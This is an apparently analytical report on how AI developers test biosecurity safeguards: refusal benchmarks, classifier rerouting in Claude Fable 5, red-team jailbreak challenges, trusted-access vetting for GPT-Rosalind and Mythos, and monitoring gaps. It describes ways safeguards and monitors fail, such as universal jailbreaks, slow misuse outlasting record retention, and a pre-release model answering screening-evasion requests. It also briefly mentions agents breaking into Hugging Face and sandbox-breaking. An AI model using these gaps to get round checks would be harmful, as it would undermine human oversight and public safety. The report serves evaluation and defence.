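| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from Google's system around it. Gemini answered harmless prompts about as often as before, so a provider can sometimes reduce harmful answers without refusing more harmless prompts. Because these results go out of date very quickly, a refusal score should include the date of the test.

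BioTIER has limits that matter for a public service. It doesn't check whether an answer is accurate or useful, so it can't measure uplift. It also tests only single, direct requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists prompts in other languages and resistance to deliberate bypassing among the things still to be tested.

Someone whom one provider refuses can often get an answer from another model, which no single company can prevent. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. A hosted model's safeguards therefore mainly limit access to capabilities that permissive models lack. For a frontier model, these may still be the most dangerous capabilities, but developers should compare what gets past their safeguards with what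 people could get from permissive models.

### Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of the weights it also offers as Mythos 5. At launch, its classifiers redirected almost every biology query to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it preferred flagging harmless queries to missing dangerous ones because misuse could be catastrophic. It also didn't want to delay the release by weeks or months to wait for more precise classifiers.

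Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes people who used Fable to write software and never mentioned biology. Anyone studying biology would have triggered the classifiers far more often. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi described the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad.

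In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained it. This update cut biology reroutings by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give healthcare professionals more support. It still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

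The 85% figure is good evidence that the update helped legitimate users, since nearly all the blocked requests were probably harmless. It provides almost no evidence about false negatives, because misuse is too rare to affect the total much. Anthropic reports having verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Miss rates for the old and new classifiers on the same hazardous prompts would be much more informative.

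Anthropic says its old classifier had a wide safety margin, which blocked content that was very likely benign, and that the update narrowed this margin. The change weakens protection if some of the requests in the margin are harmful. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a wide margin would catch some of those requests. The narrower classifier could therefore do as well as the old one on openly hazardous prompts but worse against a capable adversary.

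This calls for fresh red-teaming. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said its testing of Fable 5 found no universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that get past the safeguards for most questions in a field. That finding dates from launch, when the classifiers were broadest.

The classifiers have since narrowed further. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 in early testing. If this cut can be combined with the earlier one, Fable now blocks about 9% as many biology requests as it did at launch. This figure is rough because Anthropic measured the cuts at different times and on different traffic.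 Anthropic says the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

### What the fallback model can do

When a classifier fires, Fable users still get a reply from another model. For biology, that model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August. This makes false positives less harmful, because someone with an innocent question gets a weaker answer instead of none, and it lets Anthropic set the classifier more cautiously than it otherwise could.

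But the fallback model may be dangerous too. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic applied strong safeguards to Opus 4.8 after its own assessment, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds develop known biological weapons. The model didn't reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Rerouting from Fable to Opus 4.8 therefore removes Fable's extra ability, which probably matters most for novel threats. For known threats, the public's protection depends largely on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

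Those safeguards seem fairly strong, since Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. But those prompts were sent to Opus directly. A rerouted request might arrive midway through a long conversation with Fable, and the fallback might respond differently. Anthropic also gives Opus 5 narrower biology safeguards than Fable, so the fallback will answer some questions that Fable's classifier stops.

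Evaluators should send hazardous prompts to Fable, follow them through any rerouting, and grade the reply the user finally receives, whichever model wrote it. Counting every rerouting as a successful refusal would make the service look safer than it is. The developer should repeat this test whenever it changes the fallback model.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Test results don't by themselves show that a service is safe enough to open to the public. Somebody has to explain how they add up. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early attempt to do this in writing. Anthropic published it in May 2025, when it adopted the stronger safeguards that its policy then called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

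1. An attacker without much expertise would need a lot of help from the model, over dozens of requests and several weeks or months.
2. To get this from a safeguarded model, the attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and accurate.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic would usually notice and fix one soon after it became public.
4. So attackers will rarely get the sustained help they need.

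The best evidence for the third premise comes from a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get a model with an earlier version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

Anthropic also compared the red-teamers' successful answers with those of a helpful-only model, using the same grading. Averaged over the eight questions, the red-teamers' answers scored about 4.8 points and the helpful-only model's about 7.0. This is the right comparison for testing a public service, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the red-teamers moved on once they had a passing score and might have scored higher by continuing. On one question, they scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model.

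In automated tests, the classifiers intended for release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts that applied known bypass techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked every exchange from an internal trial about planning an attack. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic didn't expect them to block all of it because the test leaves out clearly hazardous material.

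However, participants in the public challenge attacked a different system. Anthropic's production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target false-positive rate, so they might be easier to get past, according to the report.

Classifiers seem to be quick to repair. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of the first half of a set of attacks and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised false positives on a set of advanced but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

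Anthropic therefore expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A merit of this forecast is that later monitoring could show it to be wrong. Whether it is reassuring depends on how long an attacker needs help. Someone who needs steady help for months would find such a service very frustrating, but someone who needs it only briefly might get it during a single failure. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance, but it considers them less likely and provisionally left them out of its main analysis.

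That judgement was defensible in 2025, but it is less clearly right for a model like Fable, which can carry out long tasks by itself and might need only a few instructions to do what once took dozens of exchanges. Developers should recheck the premise for each more capable model, perhaps by limiting how often participants in an uplift trial can use the model and measuring how much the benefit shrinks.

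Anthropic set itself the qualitative standard of putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm, arguing that nobody could estimate the chance of catastrophe well enough to set a numerical target. AI Lab Watch thought the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their safeguards were pretty robust, but didn't amount to a full safety case. It was harsher on Google DeepMind, whose report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and on xAI, whose claims it found dubious. It also complained that it was unclear whether some companies' safeguards, which seemed adequate when enabled, were on all the time.

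### Different routes to the same model

A model's safeguards may be on or off depending on how a customer reaches it. People can use Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's apps, through its API, or on cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business may also have a contract that limits how long anyone keeps its data. The weights are the same in each case, but the systems around them can differ.

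Anthropic tries to keep its safeguards fairly uniform across platforms. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers apply to all Fable traffic, and Anthropic by default keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days on every platform. Forrester points out that when Fable 5 came out, this retention rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

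Many regulated businesses objected to the 30-day rule, and Anthropic has made two exceptions. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. From autumn 2026, Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a customer hold the monitoring records in its own cloud account. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI has introduced a similar policy.

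| Route to Fable | Real-time classifiers | Records for later monitoring | Who follows up a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | On | Anthropic keeps them | Anthropic |
| Programming interface or cloud platform, standard terms | On | Anthropic's policy requires at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Enterprise contract with zero retention | On | None kept under the arrangement | Nobody can review past exchanges |
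| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | On | The customer can keep them in its own cloud account | The customer's staff, if it opts for fully automated review by Anthropic |

If the classifiers are identical on every route, a test of them on one should be a good guide to the others. This isn't true of account monitoring, which depends on stored records and is much weaker under zero retention. Weaker monitoring may be acceptable for a bank using Fable on its own documents, since few attackers work there and the bank watches its staff. But a stolen login would be harder to spot, and Anthropic says that thieves have already misused enterprise customers' credentials.

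When the customer holds the records, the automated system may correctly flag a worrying pattern, but the response still depends on whether the customer's staff recognise a biological threat and act on it. A bank's security team, for example, has a lot of experience with fraud but probably very little with virology. Anthropic could test how customers respond by sending them harmless practice warnings and recording what they do and how long they take.

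Capability can also vary between access routes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card about teams of testers who ran into significant operational problems, some of which came from particular products and their tools, and not necessarily from the model. A tester who found Fable unhelpful in a clumsy app might find it more helpful through the programming interface.

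In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic commits to testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across products, and to reconsidering them before it offers a model in a new product or lets customers retrain it. Outside evaluators can run a simpler version of this test by buying access through each route and running the same prompts on the same day. They should include products that other companies build on the model. Anthropic allows some of those companies to extend zero retention to their own business customers, and the person typing the request may then be two contracts away from Anthropic.

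## What should be tested when only vetted organisations or the developer's own staff have access?

Trusted access protects mostly by keeping dangerous people away from the model, whereas a public service relies mostly on stopping dangerous answers. The provider lets the model refuse less, and to compensate it vets its customers, binds them by contract, requires them to secure their accounts and monitors what they do.

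A low refusal rate is intended here, so it is weaker evidence of danger than it would be for a public chatbot. The developer needs to find out whether an unsuitable organisation can get approved, whether anyone would notice if an approved user or someone with a stolen login misused the model, and how long it would take to cut off their access.

The formula for comparing settings includes the number of attempts by people with access. As an invented example, suppose ten unsuitable organisations apply and the vetting catches nine. One of the approved customers' 50,000 users wants to build a weapon, and criminals take over two accounts for the same purpose. Perfect vetting would remove only one of these four sources of attempts. But if 100 unsuitable organisations applied and the vetting caught 90, ten would get in, and better vetting would help a great deal. Nobody knows which case is closer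 to the truth, so a developer has to test both the vetting and the monitoring.

### What OpenAI changed for GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI launched its GPT-Rosalind series in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June. OpenAI built it by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship model, on life-science data. It also trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026) and made trusted access the primary safeguard.

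OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But unlike OpenAI's more widely available models, it has no automated system that blocks a dangerous answer while it is being written. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse using safety classifiers, patterns in the account's activity, information from the customer and, in some cases, review by specialists. It can then restrict or revoke access, but the user may already have read a dangerous answer.

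OpenAI rated the model High in biology and below Critical, the same rating it gave GPT-5.5. The card compares both models with GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times as much compute.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished lab protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
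| Biological-risk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is clearly ahead only on the first test. That test has 156 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about four points. Rosalind's nine-point lead over GPT-5.5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On virology, Rosalind is slightly behind both of the other models, which OpenAI attributes to Rosalind not being specifically trained in virology or in creating biological threats. Rosalind averages 55.5% over the four tests, compared with 53.4% for GPT-5.5 and 55.8% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Averaging such different tests is crude, but the result doesn't suggest that Rosalind is far more capable than the other two models.

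The card also includes two tests of sequence design and prediction, on which Rosalind scored far below OpenAI's levels of concern. On tests of ordinary scientific work, Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 ranged from about one point in genomics to seven in laboratory work.

The safeguards differ much more than the scores do. GPT-5.5 has real-time blocking and more refusals, while Rosalind has vetting and monitoring instead. A reader couldn't tell from the table alone which of the three models OpenAI keeps from the public. If refusals lowered GPT-5.5's scores, the difference in underlying ability could be even smaller, but the card doesn't specify whether OpenAI tested it with refusals on.

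Infobae reports that, in results published in October, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of the questions on the biological-risk knowledge test, compared with 9.4% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Vetted customers who moved from version 5.5 to version 6 therefore got a model that refused these questions about five times as often. OpenAI had trained version 5.5 specifically to answer such questions, whereas version 6 has the same weights as the public model, which may explain why it refuses more often.

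Readers could also easily misjudge progress between versions by comparing the October figures with earlier ones. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on tasks from practising scientists. In October, OpenAI reported 44.0% for the same model on what appears to be the same kind of test, and 61.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6. The new model looks slightly worse than the old one if its score is compared with the June figure. OpenAI presumably changed the tasks or the scoring, so only the two October figures are comparable.

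The June card includes six biological capability tests but no measured test of the safeguards. Vetting is the primary safeguard for this release. OpenAI describes how it vets applicants, looks for misuse and can revoke access, but doesn't report how often any of these measures works or how often the model refuses requests about weapons.

### Refusals when nothing blocks the answer

If no classifier blocks answers in real time, the model's refusals are the last barrier before a dangerous answer reaches the user. A test of the public version can miss a fault in those refusals, because its classifier may block answers that the model should have refused to give.

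SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault of this kind. OpenAI gave the testers access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release on 17 November. The testers compared configurations built on the same saved copy of the model, including one with the full safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one without any biological safeguards. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when the classifiers were off, but the system refused every time with the full safeguards on.

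SecureBio reported the fault to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. The fault would have made little difference to the public, as long as the classifiers kept working. But if OpenAI had given vetted customers the early version without real-time blocking, as it did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, those customers could have got answers to nearly all of the requests. Previous models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused in the same test, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on their results to judge the early version.

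Faults like this can be less obvious. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards on its programming interface, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. A monitor that reads the exchange afterwards might notice this, but the user would already have the information.

A developer should test refusals on the exact version that vetted customers will use, with the same classifiers turned off. BioTIER's separate sets of hazardous and dual-use prompts would suit this test. A good trusted-access model should answer most of the dual-use prompts and refuse nearly all of the hazardous ones. Scientists gain very little from being vetted if the model refuses both sets. If it answers both, the provider is relying entirely on vetting and monitoring.

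Refusal tests cannot solve the problem of disguised intent, though. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, says that scientific research and the creation of biological weapons look very similar. His comment appears in Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian report based on a TIME magazine article. A model trained to refuse malicious requests will mostly refuse people who reveal their malice. An approved scientist with a plausible project has no reason to reveal any malice and knows how to make a request sound like ordinary work.

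### Who does the vetting

OpenAI approves organisations, and the organisations choose the users. OpenAI's application form for the research preview, *Request access*, required applicants to show that they did legitimate research with clear public benefit. They also needed procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and a way to remove access promptly. The person submitting the form had to certify that the answers were accurate, show government identification and give basic information about the business.

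An identity check can stop someone who invents a name, and OpenAI also verifies non-government businesses and screens them for compliance. These checks don't show what an employee of a real company intends to do. A company's declaration that it controls insider risk is fairly weak evidence unless somebody inspects the controls.

An approved customer must give access only to people who need it, and only as much as they need. If an attacker already works there, the relevant vetting is whatever the employer did when it hired them. Approved organisations may therefore carry very different risks. One might be a company with 20 strictly supervised users, and another a large institute where hundreds of people share facilities and visitors come and go.

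In 2025 Anthropic used similar criteria for the few users exempt from its classifiers' restrictions. It manually reviewed each organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. Manual review can catch an odd application that a checklist would miss, but it depends on the reviewer and gets harder to do well as a programme grows.

In September, OpenAI brought GPT-Rosalind out of research preview and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Reviewers must now judge companies and institutes from many countries, whose registers and laws differ. If OpenAI had tested its vetting on American companies in April, the result might not hold for the wider pool of applicants in November.

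Infobae reports that approved users of GPT-Rosalind-6 must also have a qualified person review its output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. This should catch honest mistakes, such as a plan that would accidentally create something hazardous, but it won't stop someone who intends harm, because they can skip the review.

### Research and Discovery access

OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind in two tiers, Research and Discovery, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and a version of GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and it uses the existing 5.5 model with different safeguards and stricter monitoring. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review before it can move up to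 Research.

Tiers make sense because they limit the damage from a mistake in vetting. If OpenAI wrongly approves an applicant for Discovery, that applicant gets a more restricted system than a Research customer would. Tiers also make it easier to approve a scientist whose work is clearly useful but doesn't need the most permissive model.

Each tier is a separate configuration, so it needs its own safeguard tests. Capability results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should largely carry over to Discovery, but a refusal rate measured on Research would not. Testers could send the same prompts to GPT-5.5, Discovery and Research and check that refusals become less frequent in that order. They should also check whether a Discovery user can reach the Research models through another product or workspace.

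That second check matters because large customers have complicated permissions. In workspaces where administrators create their own roles, a person may hold several at once, and a permission that is off in one role can still be on in another. An administrator might remove someone from a project and wrongly believe their access has ended. OpenAI tells administrators to review all of a person's roles for this reason. Exploiting such a mistake would take no special skill, because the person could keep using the model as before.

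Approved customers may use the models only for internal work and can't offer outsiders access through a product or an AI agent. This keeps the number of users small and makes them easier to trace. A provider could test compliance by looking for accounts whose traffic seems to come from many unrelated people.

### Mythos and the Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic gives biologists access to Claude Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government. Security teams apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program. Separate programmes seem sensible, because a good record in defending computer networks doesn't justify giving somebody unrestricted help with virology.

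Mythos 5.2 and GPT-Rosalind-6 share their weights with public models, so vetted users get the same abilities with fewer restrictions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had extra biology training, so its vetted users also get a slightly more capable model.

Restricting one product won't help much if the same company offers a similar ability elsewhere with lighter checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on the protein design test, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and a score below 82.6% for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic ever lifts the biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 for some customers, they should face much the same vetting as Mythos users.

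The companies also differ in what records they keep. By default, Anthropic applies the same 30-day retention rule to Mythos as to Fable. Some customers in the cyber programme who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards become available. Anthropic states no such exception for biologists. At OpenAI, approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically turn on zero retention, but applicants can choose among data-handling options. An evaluator assessing how well OpenAI can monitor a customer therefore has to ask what that customer agreed to.

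Keeping exchanges for thirty days may not be long enough to investigate slow misuse. If someone spreads a project over three months, an investigator who becomes suspicious at the end will find only the last month's exchanges, unless the company has already saved the earlier ones. A week-long detection test wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the records. A biology company can understand a warning about virology better than a bank can, but the person who receives it may be the suspect's colleague or manager, or the suspect. Anthropic could require that warnings go to someone outside the research team, and send practice warnings to check that they do.

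### The developer's own staff

An AI company's staff are a small, known group, and the company interviewed them before hiring them. But some of them use models that never refuse requests, because they need these for testing. They may also have a new model months before anyone else.

Early versions can have faults that nobody has found yet. For example, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's screening-evasion requests, a fault that OpenAI fixed before launch. A safety test shortly before release comes too late to protect against misuse during internal deployment. A developer needs at least a quick round of biological tests before it first gives a model to its staff, and another when the model improves substantially.

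A developer's employees may have access to a laboratory as well as a model. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built its own wet laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its life sciences work, confirmed this and said that the company also works with outside partners. An employee with laboratory access would have equipment, scientific colleagues and potentially a less restricted model in one place. This doesn't make such a person likely to attack anyone, but we can learn very little from the bench trial with novices about how much the model would help them.

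People who test models for biological danger are the hardest to monitor because they routinely ask alarming questions, which makes their traffic look like misuse. If the company exempts them from monitoring, it will have the least oversight of the people with the most dangerous access. It would be better for them to register their planned tests in advance and for a reviewer outside the team to compare the plans with the usage records. Some tests could also require a second person to approve the use of an unrestricted model.

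OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has less than a page on internal deployment and more than 20 on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended. Page counts are a crude guide to a company's priorities, and concern about the models is understandable after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. But a model that ignores its instructions is a different problem from an employee who uses an obedient model to do harm. A monitor that is good at detecting disobedient models may miss the employee, because the model would not be behaving unusually.

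A developer could adapt a method from the Astra card, in which OpenAI simulated its staff's use of Codex, its coding product, to forecast how the model might misbehave. The developer could simulate internal biology work, add harmless stand-ins for misuse by an employee, and count how many its monitors catch. This test would be easy to repeat and wouldn't require staff to pose as malicious insiders.

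Testing people as well would still be worthwhile. A monitor in a simulation only has to raise a flag, but in a company someone also has to read it, take it seriously when it concerns a respected colleague, and act. Theft of the weights by an employee is a separate danger because it would end the company's control altogether.

### What happens to the scientists who don't get in

Restricting access has drawbacks even if every decision is correct. Many chatbots refuse to say which mutations help the COVID virus spread. This matters little to most people but a lot to some researchers. James Diggans, who heads policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, finds such limits frustrating but thinks they are the right decision, Vesti.bg reports. He was talking about refusals that apply to everyone. Trusted access removes some of that frustration for approved researchers but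 leaves open whether the approvals are fair.

The requirements favour large institutions. A pharmaceutical company already has a compliance department, enterprise security and somebody to put in charge of safety, while a four-person laboratory doing equally legitimate work may have none of these. OpenAI's first customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. At launch, only organisations in the United States could qualify.

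OpenAI has since answered part of this objection by opening the programme to the rest of the world and creating an academic plan for laboratories at US universities. A laboratory's lead scientist can apply for the plan without an enterprise agreement, but it doesn't include the programming interface, and enterprise data protections don't automatically apply. A small laboratory at a university in Kenya or Brazil can't use this plan, so it needs an institutional agreement with OpenAI.

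OpenAI also has a programme for defensive work, Rosalind Biodefense. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic groups, non-profits and small or medium-sized teams can apply, and that OpenAI covers the cost of access. Early partners include the vaccine initiative CEPI and SecureDNA, which uses the model for DNA screening. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also extends access to government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. The programme helps teams that work on diagnostics or outbreak response, but it is less useful to someone who studies an obscure plant virus out of curiosity, even though that work might turn out to matter.

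Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, which help those who can't afford Claude. A scientist whose work Fable's classifiers keep rerouting would still have to apply for Mythos through the verification programme.

Another objection is that private companies shouldn't make these decisions at all. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compares this to letting companies decide how much pollution to put in a child's drinking water. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the federal government has a role. OpenAI replies that trusted access lets it give verified users more capable systems sooner while it manages the risk.

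That reply is a decent defence of restricting access, but it doesn't address who should set the rules. A government could set minimum standards and hear appeals from rejected applicants, which a company has little reason to do well. Government control also has drawbacks. Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time under export controls, and Anthropic later restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A laboratory abroad that had built its work around the model would have had good reason to object.

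Unfair exclusion may also be bad for safety. A rejected scientist can turn to an open-weight model, but the provider then loses the chance to monitor that person, and the scientist gets a worse tool. This is a reason to help honest applicants meet the requirements, perhaps by letting a university or a national body run the security controls for many small laboratories. It doesn't justify approving everyone, since a rejected attacker could also turn to an open-weight model.

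To make the fairness of its vetting partly measurable, a provider could publish how many applications it receives and approves, and how long decisions take, by country and type of institution. A low approval rate for small laboratories wouldn't prove bias, because their security may be weaker. But a large gap between applicants with similar security would need an explanation.

### How to test the gate

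A developer can test access controls with much the same methods that companies use to test other security measures.

| What could go wrong | Exercise | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuitable organisation gets approved | Mock applications, some with flaws that reviewers ought to catch | Share of flawed applications approved, and share of sound ones rejected |
| An approved user misuses the model | A volunteer at a consenting customer sends harmless requests that mimic misuse | Share of exercises detected, and time to detection |
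| A thief uses a stolen login | Testers take over a practice account with permission | Share detected, and number of requests answered first |
| Access continues after the provider ends it | Testers try every product and route after revocation | Time from the decision to the last successful request |

A few senior people at the provider should know about the mock applications, but the reviewers shouldn't. Cooperating companies could lend their names so nobody has to forge identity documents. The exercise should include sound applications from small and foreign institutions, because reviewers could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting every unfamiliar applicant.

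It also takes many applications to show that mistakes are rare. If reviewers reject 30 out of 30 flawed applications, the true approval rate for such applications could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 flawed applications with no approvals, which is probably too many to submit without the reviewers noticing. A smaller exercise can still find serious weaknesses. Three approvals out of 30 would be enough to justify changing the procedure.

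Detection exercises should cover each way of keeping records and last long enough to imitate misuse carried out slowly. For a fair test, the volunteer's requests have to resemble the customer's normal work and change purpose gradually, because a sudden burst of alarming questions would be much easier to catch.

Waiting for people to review a case and respond is probably the slowest part of revoking a user's access. OpenAI says a change to a user's role in ChatGPT can take up to five minutes to take effect. In an invented example, a classifier flags a user one day after misuse begins, a specialist looks at the case six days later, the customer takes ten days to answer questions, and OpenAI decides the day after that. The user has had access for 18 days, and making the software instant would shorten that by at most five minutes. Suspending access while waiting for the customer's answer could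 shorten it far more, although this would sometimes interrupt innocent research.

Whether 18 days is too long depends on the attacker. In arguing for its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic assumed that someone without much expertise would need help over several weeks or months. An experienced scientist might need only a few good answers in one afternoon. Monitoring is therefore likely to work better against a struggling insider than against a skilled one, and trusted access is meant for skilled people.

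OpenAI reports no results from exercises of this kind in the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals and classifiers, but not the vetting of customers. Providers could publish the rates and times from such exercises without revealing which flaws the reviewers missed or which patterns the monitors look for.

A state could set up a company that does real research for years and passes every check honestly. Mock applications can't imitate such a company, so even excellent results would leave a gap. Against such an applicant, a provider has to rely on government intelligence, monitoring after approval, and withholding the most dangerous capabilities from customers who don't need them.

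## How does access to biological design tools change the evaluation?

OpenAI's vetted customers can use GPT-Rosalind with specialised biology software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to similar software without asking permission. This software includes biological design tools, which work directly with proteins, genes or genomes. Testing a language model and a design tool separately leaves out what the tool would add to the model and how much easier the model might make the tool to use.

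### What the tools do

Some biological design tools make predictions. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence and scores how reliable the prediction is. Other tools propose something new, such as a protein that should attach to a particular target in the body. Scientists use these tools to develop drugs, vaccines and gene therapies, but someone could misuse a few of them to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

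Biological design tools can't give explanations or plan a project. As Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) points out, users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. This takes expertise in both biology and computing, and a language model might supply some of it.

Familiar evaluation methods don't fit biological design tools well. A red-teamer can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but a design tool returns a sequence or a number. The only sure way to know whether a design works is to make it and measure it. Nobody should do that with a dangerous design, so testers use harmless ones.

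The computing power used to train a tool is also a poor guide to whether it needs testing. The largest training runs for biology-specific models are about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, so a compute threshold set for language models would miss all of these models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says self-regulation is less likely to work for these tools than among a handful of AI companies, because many research groups in different countries build them.

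The Forum thinks that combining agents with design tools could lower barriers for less skilled people or increase the maximum harm that experts could cause. An evaluation that doesn't separate these two effects won't show whether to worry more about novices or about state programmes.

### Separating the tool's contribution from the model's

Evaluators need to answer three questions:

1. What can the tool do for someone who already knows how to use it?
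2. Does a language model let a less skilled person operate it?
3. Do the model and the tool together achieve more than either does alone?

A complete trial would need eight groups. Novices and experts would each attempt the same harmless design task with ordinary resources, with a language model added, with a design tool added, or with both. A laboratory would then check which designs worked. Suppose these were the success rates (all invented):

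| | Neither | Language model | Design tool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0% | 2% | 4% | 35% |
| Experts | 5% | 8% | 40% | 44% |

The tool raises experts' success from 5% to 40%. Novices can do little with it until they also have the model, which brings their success close to that of the experts. Adding the model to the tool raises experts' success by only four percentage points. In this example, then, the pairing greatly lowers barriers but hardly raises the ceiling. If the experts had scored 80% with both, it would have raised the ceiling too.

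Smaller trials can mislead. Comparing only the first and last groups of novices would show a 35-point gain, but not that neither the model nor the tool achieves much alone. A trial with only experts would suggest that the model hardly matters.

Eight groups would be expensive. Finding out whether the model helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many people as measuring an equally large average benefit. Because the design work happens on a computer, testers can use AI agents instead of recruits for some of it. They could compare an agent without the tool, an agent with it, and an expert using the tool without AI. This would show whether the agent can replace the expert, but not whether a novice could direct the agent or notice its mistakes.

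### Can an agent operate the tools?

Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested agents based on seven frontier models, some closed and some open-weight, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). They first tested whether the agents could choose a suitable tool. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function it required. Refusals don't fully explain the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

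The agents then tried to operate two existing tools on simple tasks. They had some success, but most couldn't use the tools consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge, but the extra detail didn't reliably help.

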